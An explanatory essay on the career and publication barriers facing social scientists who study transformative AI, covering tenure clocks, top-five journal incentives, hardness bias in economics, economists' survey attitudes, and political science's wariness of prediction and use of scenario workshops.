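# Career and publication barriers for social scientists studying transformative AI

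## What this research is and how social scientists build careers

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some economists, political scientists and sociologists study how it would affect people's incomes, relations between governments, and how people spend their time. There are few of these researchers given the size of the subject, and several of the more direct attempts to study it have come from AI companies and think tanks instead of university departments. Explanations for the shortage range from how journals choose papers to disbelief in the technology.

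Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), rather than in a social science journal. The short definition is AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer one counts AI as transformative if it meets any of three descriptions. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

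Transformative AI does not need a humanlike mind. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the 2024 draft of a research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out that AGI describes a technology, while transformative AI describes its results. A system that sped up a few important sciences could therefore qualify as transformative even if it were useless at everything else.

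The definition is imprecise. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to, and Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the phrase misunderstood it. Some people have tried to quantify it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a threshold of at least 30% annual output growth, about ten times the average rate of the industrial age. A referee new to the term has good reason to ask which definition the author is using.

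Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and thought that nobody could forecast it with much certainty. Much of the research avoids relying on a forecast by using scenario analysis, in which the researcher assumes a possible future and works out what would follow, without claiming that it will happen. The clearest example is a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of American research economists, held at Stanford in September 2025. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, recounts that Brynjolfsson opened the conference by asking participants to "suspend disbelief". They were to assume something like millions of AI systems, each as able as the best human minds and ten to a hundred times as fast, and consider what that would mean for their own specialty. The conference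 produced sixteen papers.

### Three questions, one from each discipline

Economists ask who would receive income if wages collapsed. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, and divides that work into bottleneck tasks, which unhindered growth depends on, and supplementary tasks, which it does not. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck task, while people may keep some of the supplementary ones. Output then becomes linear in computing power and labor. A stripped-down version fits on one line:

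Y = aC + wL

Here Y is output, C is computing power, a is what a unit of computing power produces, L is the number of workers and w is the wage. The wage settles at what the computing power needed to reproduce a worker's output could earn elsewhere. If C keeps growing while w and L stay constant, labor's share of income, wL/Y, approaches zero, whether or not the wage ends up below today's. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of the computers, and a state that relies on taxing wages has to tax something else.

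By contrast, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, has calculated modest productivity gains for the near term. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces the differences between estimates to assumptions about how many tasks AI can take over, how easily it substitutes for people and how fast firms reorganize. This is encouraging for scenario analysis, because critics can debate assumptions that an author has written down.

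Political scientists ask how states would behave in a race to build AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the main danger. Sarah Kreps sees it in a long period when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, which makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a nuclear rival, and worries more about small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, and a center at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned these papers, and they appeared as a RAND publication, not in a political science journal.

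Sociologists can ask how life without work affects status and family life. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people who already live without a paid job or could afford to. Losing work involuntarily harms life satisfaction and health. Retirees generally do well if they chose to stop. Most lottery winners keep working. Spouses who depend on a partner's income also do well if the arrangement suits them, but they find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship. The most telling result is that unemployed people's wellbeing can rise when they reach retirement age, even though their income and daily routine haven't changed, presumably because nobody expects them to have a job any more.

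*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists divorce and withdrawal from community life among the effects of job loss, and *What is Work For?* (2026) links fear of losing social standing to support for nostalgic, anti-establishment parties. All of this evidence comes from societies in which most adults still work, and Chan and colleagues accept that none of their groups is a direct analogue for any particular future. The question is still sociological, and the four people who wrote that review work at Google DeepMind.

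### AI that exists and AI that does not

A growing number of social scientists study AI, but most of them study systems already in use, which takes different methods from studying transformative AI. In *Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence*, Joyce, Smith-Doerr and colleagues (2021) proposed an agenda about inequality and the politics of algorithms, data and code. A researcher can find out whether a hiring algorithm disadvantages women by obtaining its decisions and counting them. No such data exist on what marriage would be like after the end of paid work, so anyone studying that question must reason from a model or from people in partly similar circumstances.

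The line is blurry in practice. *Introduction* (2026), the opening chapter of an American Political Science Association (APSA) task force report, covers AI's effects on democracy, national security and the labor market, with an epilogue on the sudden arrival of AI agents. The line also shifts over time. Agrawal and colleagues recall that the NBER's 2019 volume on AI dealt mainly with narrow systems, each good at one kind of task; general-purpose models arrived within a few years. A few scholars do cross it. The announcement of APSA's 2025 workshop, *International Politics of AI*, raised the prospect of arms races and great power war, though it prefaced this with "More speculatively". *A sociology without humans* (2026), on AI as a threat to humanity, appeared in the journal *Current Sociology*.

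Transformative AI has become a respectable subject among leading economists. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warned of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and called for more research. Acemoglu was among the signatories. Signing takes a laureate an afternoon at most, but a junior professor who answers the call for research has to spend several years on papers whose publication depends on editors and referees.

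### How a paper gets into a journal

Suppose an assistant professor of economics has written a model of how governments could raise money once wages make up only a small part of national income. The first step is to post it online as a working paper, which other fields call a preprint. This is a paper made public before, or without, peer review. Colleagues can read and cite it that day, but nobody has vetted it, and some servers attach a notice saying so. Every paper on APSA's server carries one, including *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), which applies an established theory of great power rivalry to AI.

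The author then submits the paper to one journal at a time. Under the American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy*, the editor assigns each manuscript to a coeditor, who may reject it without consulting referees, which economists call a desk rejection. The coeditor considers how likely the paper is to meet the journal's standards, how broad its topic is and how much it would interest the journal's readers. Because two of these criteria concern the topic, an editor who finds the premise outlandish can reject the paper without finding a mistake in it.

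If the paper gets past this stage, the coeditor sends it to specialist referees, who write reports on its merits. Review at this journal is single-blind, meaning that the referees know who the author is but the author doesn't know who they are. A well-known name can therefore help an unusual paper, an advantage that unknown authors lack. The coeditor reads the reports, consults a second coeditor, and then either rejects the paper or invites the author to revise and resubmit it. The author answers the criticisms, often with new analysis, and the referees may well review the paper again. If all goes well, the coeditor conditionally accepts it. The paper joins the queue for an issue only after the data editor checks that the author has supplied the data and code others would need to replicate the results. Rejection at any stage usually means starting over at another journal. The publication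 lag is the time from first submission, or from the first public version, to publication.

The research agenda that grew out of the 2024 draft shows what the route can look like for people in secure positions. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges", from economic growth to human wellbeing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried out the ideas at a workshop in March 2024, circulated the draft that autumn, and released the NBER working paper in September 2025. The published version followed in November 2026, some two years after the draft, in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a society of computer scientists. An agenda is not a typical research article, so one shouldn't read too much into where it appeared. Still, three established professors could publish there without much risk to their careers,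 and a junior economist might not be able to.

### The tenure clock and what each discipline counts

An assistant professor on the usual American track is on probation. Under the norms in the American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, probation should last no more than seven years, and the university must decide whether to grant tenure, a permanent post, at least twelve months before it ends. The decision therefore comes by the end of the sixth year, and a candidate who is denied tenure has one last year to find another job. People call this schedule the tenure clock. Departments also need time to collect letters from senior professors elsewhere, so the record that counts is roughly what a candidate has had accepted in five years. A paper that spends eighteen months at one journal before being rejected has used up almost a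 third of that time.

Departments have also come to expect more. Savage and Olejniczak (2022), in *More journal articles and fewer books*, cite one finding that publishing expectations for a first job or a promotion in the social sciences have doubled since the early 1990s. Their own study counted what tenured and tenure-track professors at American universities with doctoral programs published over two five-year periods:

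| Discipline | Articles per professor, 2007–2011 | Articles per professor, 2015–2019 | Books per professor, 2007–2011 | Books per professor, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 5.26 | 5.41 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Political science | 3.76 | 4.62 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Sociology | 4.47 | 6.05 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

By the later period, political scientists were producing three times as many books per head as economists, and sociologists more than twice as many. Norwegian records show a similar pattern, with journals accounting for 75% of economists' publications and 46% of sociologists' (*Patterns of internationalization and criteria for research assessment*). These figures record what professors write, which is only indirect evidence of what promotion committees want. Noy and Noy (2022) address the requirements directly in *The Short-Termism of ‘Hard’ Economics*, writing that a book is often a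 de facto requirement for tenure or promotion in the other social sciences, while economists depend on refereed articles, above all in the "top five" journals (the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *American Economic Review*).

This matters for transformative AI because a scenario often takes many pages to develop. An author has to set out the assumptions, defend them and follow the consequences through several parts of society. Political scientists and sociologists can get professional credit for doing that in a book, while economists mostly have to narrow the question to fit one article. This advantage may be shrinking, since books per professor fell by 23% in both political science and sociology between the two periods, while articles rose. A book also takes up much of the time before a tenure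 decision, and if the project fails, the author may have little other work to show.

### The suspected barriers

People who want more of this research tend to suspect that four things hold it back. Journals are slow, and AI changes so fast that a paper can be out of date before it appears. Disciplinary norms favor claims that can be tested against data and discourage speculation. A young scholar who writes about machines replacing most human work may seem like a crank to a hiring committee. And much of the existing discussion takes place in a rival culture of preprints and posts on AI safety forums, chiefly LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, where a good argument can find readers within days but does not count toward tenure.

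How much weight each of these deserves is disputed. Noy and Noy argue that economists' preference for precise methods, which George Akerlof called hardness bias, keeps out research on the far future, including the risks of AI. Some suspect that political scientists and sociologists take transformative AI more seriously in private than in public. This would be preference falsification, which means stating a view that differs from one's private view because of what others may think. Defenders of the disciplines answer that caution is appropriate when nobody can check the predictions. Enthusiasts for preprints and forums doubt that journals are worth the wait. It is also possible that most social scientists have looked at the claims about AI and don't believe them. Each explanation would leave different evidence. If the gatekeepers (the editors, referees and senior professors who control publication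 and hiring) are keeping the work out, there should be papers that people wrote and journals refused. If scholars fear for their reputations, what they say anonymously should differ from what they say under their own names. If they honestly doubt the claims, few will have written such papers, and faster or friendlier journals would change very little.

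## The case that economics shuts this work out

The fullest case against the gatekeepers concerns economics and comes from two economists, Noy and Noy, a professor in New Zealand and his child, who was then a doctoral student at MIT. They wrote it in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, for *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). Longtermism is the view that our decisions should give heavy weight to their effects on the very distant future, so the argument covers climate change as well as AI.

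Noy and Noy start from the observation that economists had produced very little of this research, although their field looks well equipped for it. Its basic tools deal with trade-offs over time and with rivals who react to each other, and many economists find the long-term future interesting. Organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have long recommended an economics PhD as preparation for studying that future. Noy and Noy blame the shortage on unwritten rules about method, which they sort into norms of typology, exclusion and omission.

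### How the norms would treat one project

They expect economists to struggle to publish, for example, a study of which institutions would best protect people's welfare in an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and transform economic growth. An economist doing this study might compare a public fund that owns computing power, a tax on computing power, and an international body that licenses the most powerful systems. She would need a model of how AI companies would react to each, some history of how countries have coped with sudden oil wealth, and AI researchers' forecasts of how fast the explosion would happen.

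Norms in economics require a paper to be one of three kinds: theoretical, empirical or structural. Theory papers either introduce a mechanism, such as George Akerlof's account of how a market can unravel when sellers know more than buyers about quality, or offer a framework for a general problem, such as how much each generation should save. Theorists prize generality, so a paper on a mechanism that operates only in China's regulation of AI research would be hard to publish, however important the mechanism. Empirical papers estimate the effect of one change on one outcome, such as class size on later earnings. Economists may publish hundreds of papers on whether one factor or another affects an outcome, but very few on which factors explain most of it. Structural papers model a particular market or system, fit the model to data, and calculate what would have happened under a different policy.

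The study of institutions doesn't fit any of these. A theorist would find it too tied to particular arrangements, and there is no past intelligence explosion from which to estimate an effect. Structural modelling comes closest, and Noy and Noy think it may be the nearest thing to ideal longtermist research. But a structural model would need numbers for things nobody has observed, such as how soon AI that designs AI would run into diminishing returns. Referees from each specialty could therefore be right, by their own standards, to reject the paper.

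Economics has norms against relying on some kinds of evidence. Interviews, focus groups, case studies and historians' non-statistical work can motivate an economics paper or support its discussion, but they can't be its main evidence. Economists are also wary of pooled expert forecasts. These norms rule out the oil history and the AI researchers' predictions, so the economist is left with her model. She then has trouble saying which institution is best, because economists prefer to infer values from what people do in markets instead of defending values of their own. For example, they typically use the returns on financial assets to calculate the social discount rate, which determines how much less a benefit counts the later it arrives. She can't infer the value of protection from an intelligence explosion in this way, because no market shows what people would pay for it.

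Norms of omission apply to work that is allowed but rarely rewarded, including books, policy-relevant research, interdisciplinary collaboration and open speculation. An economist studying transformative AI could turn her project into a book or send it to a leading political science journal. But according to Noy and Noy, even a paper in *Nature* or *Science* would help her career much less than one in a top-five economics journal. Until she has tenure, studying how existing software affects wages would be a safer choice.

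### The preference for hard methods

Noy and Noy trace all of these norms to the hardness bias that the Nobel laureate Akerlof identified. Akerlof's *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) proposes that the profession rewards "hard" research and penalizes "soft" research, and so neglects important problems that are difficult to study with hard methods. In Central Banking's summary, *Akerlof warns economics is biased against methods seen as ‘soft’*, physics is at the hard end of the scale and history is at the soft end. Within economics, numbers count as harder than words, and methods that isolate a cause count as especially hard.

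In *Sins of Omission*, the slides for an earlier talk, Akerlof (2017) describes a multi-tasking problem, economists' term for what happens when an employer pays for only some parts of a job and workers neglect the rest. If economics means simple models and statistics, economists will work on problems that are easy to study with those methods.

The preference has benefits, as Noy and Noy acknowledge. Economists are less likely than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause, and they state their mechanisms more precisely. Noy and Noy don't claim that the norms do harm on average, and they admit to generalizing broadly about a profession with many exceptions. They want the norms loosened at the margin, which is at least feasible because economists adopted them only in the past thirty to fifty years.

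Their best argument for loosening concerns what happens to imperfect evidence. Under current norms a finding either meets the accepted standard for showing cause and effect or counts for almost nothing. A Bayesian would instead let every observation shift her beliefs by an amount that depends on its strength:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An interview study with a ratio of two doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true, which matters much more when there is no other evidence than when a dozen good experiments already exist. A strict threshold for evidence therefore does the most harm on questions with the least evidence, which include many questions about transformative AI.

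Climate change shows what can happen to such a subject once economists do take it up. William Nordhaus's pioneering model links warming to economic damage with one equation:

D = 0.00236 × ΔT²

In the formula, warming of three degrees Celsius above preindustrial levels reduces world output by about 2%, and six degrees reduces it by about 8.5%. The formula treats its coefficient as certain and doesn't allow for a tipping point. Noy and Noy attribute this to the demand for tractable mathematics and to economists' reluctance to learn from physical scientists or use experts' subjective estimates. Hard methods didn't stop economists from studying climate change, but they produced a literature that tended to leave out catastrophes, and something similar could happen with AI.

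### What a top-five paper is worth

This would matter little if economists could build careers by publishing elsewhere. Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, tested this by following the job histories of tenure-track economists hired by the top 35 American departments. In a column of the same title on an early version of the study, Heckman and Moktan (2018) estimated that, among economists hired between 1996 and 2010, having three articles in top-five journals was associated with a 370% increase in the rate of receiving tenure, compared with having published similar amounts in other journals.

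Top-five papers may simply be better, so Heckman and Moktan tried to separate the effect of the label from that of quality. They asked junior professors to imagine two candidates with the same number of articles of the same quality, only one of whom had published them in the top five. If the label made no difference, each candidate would have a 0.5 probability of being the one who gets tenure. Respondents in the ten best departments gave the top-five candidate a probability of 0.89. The survey measured perceptions, but junior professors choose projects based on what they believe about tenure.

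The top-five label is also an unreliable guide to influence. The median article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, which isn't one of the five, attracted more citations than the median article in the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies* combined. Heckman and Moktan argue that the system favors follow-up work, which referees can judge more easily, over pioneering work. They would rather have departments read candidates' papers, including unpublished ones, than rely on where the papers appeared.

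Their data show that economists have strong reasons to write whatever the top five journals will accept, but can't tell us that those journals refuse papers on transformative AI.

### What economists say they want

Noy and Noy also cite a survey in which most economists said they disliked the current norms. *What's Worth Knowing?* (Andre and Falk, 2025), the survey's latest version, supports that point but complicates Noy and Noy's account of who is to blame.

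In 2020 Andre and Falk invited 53,779 economists who had recently published in the discipline's main journals, along with 9,441 doctoral students, to take a survey. About 16% (9,921 people) responded, and the main analysis uses 7,794 published authors, weighted to match the profession. Roughly half of them answered questions about the aims of research, including whether economists should give more weight to important questions or to pinning down causes than they do now. Of these respondents, 56% wanted more important questions, 26% wanted more attention to causes and 18% were content with the current balance.

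In early 2022 the researchers asked another 1,136 economists to guess how their colleagues had answered, and which kinds of papers they found easier to place in good journals.

| Proposed change | Economists in favor | Average guess of support | Find the opposite kind of paper easier to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| More important questions, at the cost of causal identification | 56% | 32% | 62% |
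| More use of other disciplines | 79% | 41% | 59% |
| More disruptive research | 67% | 37% | 63% |

Over 90% of respondents underestimated their colleagues on each question. Four in five also said publishing well was central to their choice of topic. So people who want bolder research may avoid it because they wrongly think others don't want it.

Journal editors answered much like other respondents. Among 174 editors and advisory board members at the top fifty journals, 54% favored important questions over causal identification and 65% favored more disruptive work. If these answers are sincere, most of them aren't defending hardness. Andre and Falk suggest that economists are stuck in a bad equilibrium, in which everybody applies a standard that most of them would like to relax. They also mention that editors may mind publishing a bad paper more than missing a good one, which would count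 against unusual work whatever the editors' tastes. Editors may also favor disruptive work in a survey but reject it when it is submitted to them.

The survey had no question about transformative AI, so it is uncertain how far these results extend to it, and two other answers are less encouraging. Given a choice between pure theory and theory about observed phenomena, 61% wanted more of the latter, and a model of a world without paid work is far from anything economists have observed. Only 22% wanted theorists to put more weight on prediction, while 47% preferred explanation. The survey is good evidence that economists would accept somewhat softer methods, but not that they want more speculation.

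### Studying the future by studying the past

The 2024 blog post *Sci-fi economics* argues that the problem lies more in the questions economists ask than in their methods. It describes the publishable unit in economics as a retrospective analysis of an experiment or a policy change. Using such a study to guide a decision requires temporal validity, the assumption that the future will resemble the past in the ways that matter. For example, a student who picks engineering because its graduates earned well over the past twenty years is assuming that they still will. Authors seldom state this assumption, which is weakest when technology is changing fast.

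The post's example is *Generative AI at Work*, a well-regarded study of call center workers who got access to an early language model. Less skilled workers improved the most. By 2024 far better models existed, and full automation of customer service looked more likely than AI continuing to assist human staff. The finding may have been correct but little help in predicting what would happen to the workers' jobs.

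The "sci-fi economics" that the post recommends is close to scenario analysis, and economists mostly wouldn't need new tools for it. The main example from AI is Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which combines estimates of which tasks AI will affect with estimates of how much productivity will rise in them. The post disputes Acemoglu's model and conclusions but praises the paper for making its assumptions explicit and giving a number that people can later check. *Sci-fi economics* attributes the rarity of such work to careerism. Many economists don't write it because they expect that no top journal would take it, which the post regards as a failure of courage.

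The claim about the publishable unit describes empirical economics fairly well, but it is wrong about theory, which doesn't need a past event to analyze. That exception also weakens the argument about hardness.

### What hardness bias can't explain

Mathematical modeling is about as rigorous as economics gets, and it works just as well on a hypothetical future as on the present. Noy and Noy accept this, and they think economic theory does very well on abstract questions about the long term and that economists face few barriers to this kind of work. In Paul Romer's theory, the way to change long-run growth is to influence innovation. Charles Jones showed that growth can't last if the population keeps shrinking. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published a proof that standard cost-benefit reasoning can break down when catastrophe is possible, even if unlikely.

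So hardness bias should block only some research on transformative AI. Economics journals would probably accept Restrepo's model of an economy in which computers can do all the work, since it consists of assumptions and proofs. They would probably reject the study of institutions for an intelligence explosion, along with most work on AI governance and on forecasting.

Noy and Noy's claim about AI is broader. They say theorists mostly build models to explain patterns in historical data, and have little appetite for models that depend on controversial assumptions about future AI. This may well be true, but it isn't hardness bias. A referee who rejects a valid proof because she finds its premise far-fetched doubts the technology, or doubts that the premise deserves journal space, but doesn't object to the method. Noy and Noy don't separate hardness bias from doubts about the premise, though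 the two problems need different remedies. Looser standards of evidence wouldn't persuade a referee who thinks full automation is a fantasy.

Shakked Noy offered a partial solution in a September 2025 comment on the EA Forum's *Summary thread* about the book. Noy argued that economic theorists value technical difficulty as well as generality, so their norms exclude arguments that are trivial to formalize along with those that are impossible to formalize. Scenario analysis is vulnerable to this because, once an author assumes that computers can do everything, some of the most important conclusions take only a few lines of algebra, and referees at a theory journal might question what the paper contributes. The amendment is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a rejected paper can now count as either too messy or too simple. A better test would be a technically demanding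 model that referees rejected because of its premise.

Noy and Noy had no such case. They listed papers that take transformative AI seriously, several by some of the most respected economists, and noted that all were unpublished working papers or book chapters in 2022. Some may never have gone to a journal, particularly if the author wrote them for an invited volume. Others may have been awaiting publication. Andre and Falk cite an estimate that accepted papers at top journals take around three years from first submission to publication, and some of the papers on the list dated only from 2020 or 2021.

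### Other explanations, and what to do

Prompted by a reviewer, Noy and Noy consider whether economists might be unaware of longtermism or reject it. They think ignorance is the larger factor and expect it to fade, since economists already tend to judge policies by adding up everyone's welfare. But they doubt awareness would be enough, because economists already neglect many questions they know are important.

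Another possibility is that economists study what governments and bodies such as the World Bank ask about, and in 2022 those institutions weren't asking about the far future. Noy and Noy reply that most economists would choose a paper in a top-five journal over a large grant. But their own example of economists rushing to study the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 suggests that outside demand matters more than their reply implies, since economists did so partly because policymakers and funders wanted answers. The pandemic generated data from its first weeks, so economists could study it without changing their methods.

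The essay omits a third explanation, that economists have understood the claims about AI and think they are wrong. This was reasonable in an essay about longtermism, but it leaves a large gap in the account of transformative AI.

In a comment in the *Summary thread*, Shakked Noy also judged that the argument had held up pretty well since 2022. Noy wrote that research on AI had grown enormously, and that most of it was short-term empirical work or backward-looking theory. Interest in more radical scenarios had grown too, with the NBER's Stanford conference about to take place, but Noy saw no sign that this interest was reaching the top journals or affecting promotions. This assessment of Noy's own prediction is based on impression rather than a count.

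Noy and Noy want academics to study the subject, not just economists at think tanks, who don't need top-five papers. Academics are far more numerous, criticize each other's work harder, and teach the next generation. But Noy and Noy write that, under current norms, longtermist research is a bad career move for a PhD student who wants a tenure-track job. They are pessimistic about early-career programs such as the scholarships that the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, offered to economics students. They tentatively suggest trying to persuade the senior economists who edit journals and influence hiring instead, since a few departments dominate the profession and change can come from the top.

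The survey evidence gives this plan some support. Many of these seniors already say they want bolder research, and in Andre and Falk's survey, economists with a top-five paper considered disruptive work easier to publish than other economists did. Heckman and Moktan also found that editors tend to stay in their posts for a long time, so winning one over could affect a journal for years.

Noy and Noy also hope that secure economists will use their freedom to do unrewarded research themselves, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2016) studied everyone who passed through the top fifty economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Both the number of papers they published and the share that were "home runs", papers with exceptionally many citations, peaked at tenure and then fell steadily for a decade.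 If tenure had led them to take more risks, they should have produced more home runs as well as more failures. Citations are a crude measure of risk, and some professors may slow down for other reasons. Still, economists who have spent six years learning what the top five journals will publish don't seem to become more adventurous after tenure.

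## Why political scientists and sociologists hold back

Political science and sociology have fewer of the rules that, according to Noy and Noy, keep this research out of economics. Scholars in both disciplines use interviews, case studies and historical comparison as their main evidence, and they get credit for books. Few would object in principle to the methods in that hypothetical study of institutions for an intelligence explosion, so hardness bias explains much less here. Yet Henry Farrell, a political scientist, observed in *AI as Governance* (2025) that the discipline had had "remarkably little to say" about AI of any kind. Farrell guessed that the technical complexity puts people off, as does the debate over whether AI will outstrip or replace human intelligence. If the second guess is right, political scientists avoid transformative AI partly because of the claims that make it important.

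This is only a guess, though, and the evidence for both disciplines is thinner than for economics. It consists mostly of essays on method, one training program's survey of its former students and a few first-person accounts. None of it is nearly as strong as Andre and Falk's survey of economists or Heckman and Moktan's career histories.

### Explanation before prediction

Many political scientists see their job as explaining why things happened. Dowding and Miller (2019), in *On prediction in political science*, defend this view by distinguishing two kinds of prediction. A scientific prediction is an implication of a theory, and it needn't concern the future. For example, the theory that democracies don't fight each other implies that a historian who studies the records of a forgotten war will find that at least one side wasn't a democracy. A pragmatic prediction is a forecast that something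 will happen, and it can be accurate without explaining anything, so a government that knows a coup is likely may still not know how to prevent it. Dowding and Miller think that explanation requires scientific prediction, and that emphasizing the pragmatic kind will lead to disappointment.

*Why Forecast?* (Dowding, 2020) compares political scientists to astronomers, who can forecast an eclipse but not when a meteorite will land on the White House lawn. Nobody thinks less of astronomy for this limit. Political scientists can forecast events that follow fairly stable patterns, such as some elections, but only when they have good data.

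By this standard, nobody should expect a political scientist to know when AGI will arrive or which country will build it first. But this is a weaker reason for avoiding the subject than it seems, because scenario analysis makes conditional claims, which are closer to Dowding's scientific predictions than to forecasts. A scholar who asks what an established theory of great power rivalry implies about a state that pulls ahead in AI is doing what Dowding and Miller recommend. However, the scholar can't check the answer until some state pulls ahead, whereas a historian can check a claim about the past in existing archives.

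Quantitative political scientists are also largely limited to studying the past, much as *Sci-fi economics* says economists are. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, discusses this problem in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, a 2026 essay for a series that OpenAI funded. He writes that retrospective studies have produced a lot of great work, but that anyone who wants to study a policy that no government has adopted is stuck.

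### The Soviet collapse and Tetlock's experts

Political scientists also have bad memories of prediction, because critics attacked them for failing to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union. Much of the later literature on forecasting, which *Comparing Political Futures* reviews, grew out of that failure. Even the optimists in this literature allowed for large errors in timing. Randall Collins argued that theory could predict large political changes, but with a margin of error measured in decades. Charles Doran claimed that a theory of how states rise and decline could predict that a shift in power was coming, but not when, and he quoted a saying from Washington that being right at the wrong time is being wrong. A forecast with a margin of decades would not help a doctoral student decide whether to write about AGI now.

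The Soviet case also supports the opposite lesson. In her book-length study of the failure, Ofira Seliktar blames assumptions that scholars had stopped noticing, which left no room for the possibility of Soviet collapse. If she is right, the specialists needed to spend more time on futures that seemed far-fetched. A political scientist could therefore cite the Soviet case either for or against speculating about AI.

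The best-known evidence against expert forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent almost twenty years collecting them. According to Cato Unbound, the forecasters were some 280 anonymous volunteers, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Each question had three possible outcomes. *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's 2005 book, gives the example of whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed, and Tetlock waited to see what happened. The results were poor enough to make famous the comparison with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, which in the long run would give every outcome an equal chance.

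In 2012, after the House of Representatives voted to cut the National Science Foundation's funding for political science, a *New York Times* op-ed cited Tetlock as proof that political prediction was doomed. *Dart-Throwing Chimps and Op-Eds* (2012), a reply on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objected that Tetlock had tested the opinions of experts, most of whom weren't academic political scientists, and not the discipline's research. It added that simple statistical models usually beat experts. One such model correctly predicted 75% of Supreme Court outcomes, while constitutional law professors got 59% right.

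This is a good defense of political science, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to study transformative AI. The Supreme Court model works because the court has decided many cases. No transition to AGI has happened, so researchers have no data to fit a model to and have to rely on expert judgment, the method that did so badly.

Tetlock later found that some people, the "superforecasters", predict events much better than chance. In *Can We Improve Predictions?*, Horgan asked whether this contradicted his earlier study, and Tetlock answered that the contradictions were more apparent than real. The later finding is encouraging for forecasting in general. But Tetlock could only score forecasts whose outcomes were already known, and success on those is weak evidence that anyone can predict an unprecedented change.

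There is no direct evidence that Tetlock's findings put anybody off AI, though they do seem to have raised a sensitive subject. In a post about the superforecasting results on the blog Duck of Minerva, an international relations scholar wrote that prediction was still an ideal in the field, even though its statistical models explain only a small part of what happens and its grand theories predict only vaguely. Scholars who feel they are failing at prediction may not want to start with AI, the hardest case available.

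### Scenarios as a source of research questions

Some political scientists use scenarios to think about the future without forecasting it. Since 2006, a group called Bridging the Gap has run an annual three-day workshop for doctoral students in international affairs, centered on a scenario exercise. Naazneen Barma, Brent Durbin, Eric Lorber and Rachel Whitlark, who have all helped lead the group's work, described the method in *International Studies Perspectives* in 2016. Bridging the Gap's *Training for Public and Policy Engagement* (2026), part of which Barma co-wrote, looks back on twenty years of the workshop.

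The exercise starts with a story about why mapmakers in Amsterdam drew California as an island. Early explorers had approached it from the south and from the north, and both parties met water they couldn't cross. A later expedition brought boats to cross the strait and ran into the Sierra Nevada. When the survivors complained, the mapmaker told them they must have been in the wrong place. Gilbert and Whitlark (2020), in *Borders, Blinders, and Mental Maps*, admit the story is apocryphal. The organizers tell it to about two dozen students each year to make them suspicious of their own mental maps.

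Before the workshop, the facilitators generally choose large demographic, environmental, economic or technological trends and combine them in unexpected ways to make two or three future worlds, usually set five to ten years ahead. Past worlds have had names like "World Without the West" and "A Sick, Sick World". Each group of students receives one world and works out what forces produced it and keep it going. The students ask what policymakers in that world would have to decide and what they would need to know. They turn the gaps in that knowledge into questions a social scientist could investigate today. The groups then compare their results, because a question that comes up in several worlds is probably worth asking whichever future occurs.

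A 2006 workshop in Geneva shows how a scenario can lead to research questions. The organizers presented a future in which a financial crisis began in the United States and caused a global recession. Many of the scholars and policymakers present said this was impossible. Oxford University Press' *Scenario analysis and political science* (2016), a blog post about the method, lists what went into the scenario, including a US housing bubble, Japanese stagnation, European quarrels over financial governance and an International Monetary Fund that lacked direction. It also lists questions a political scientist might have drawn from the scenario, such as how international organizations have survived such crises in the past and whether societies under economic stress are more likely to reject refugees. A scholar could have begun work on either question in 2006, using ordinary methods and historical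 data, and had answers by the time they were needed.

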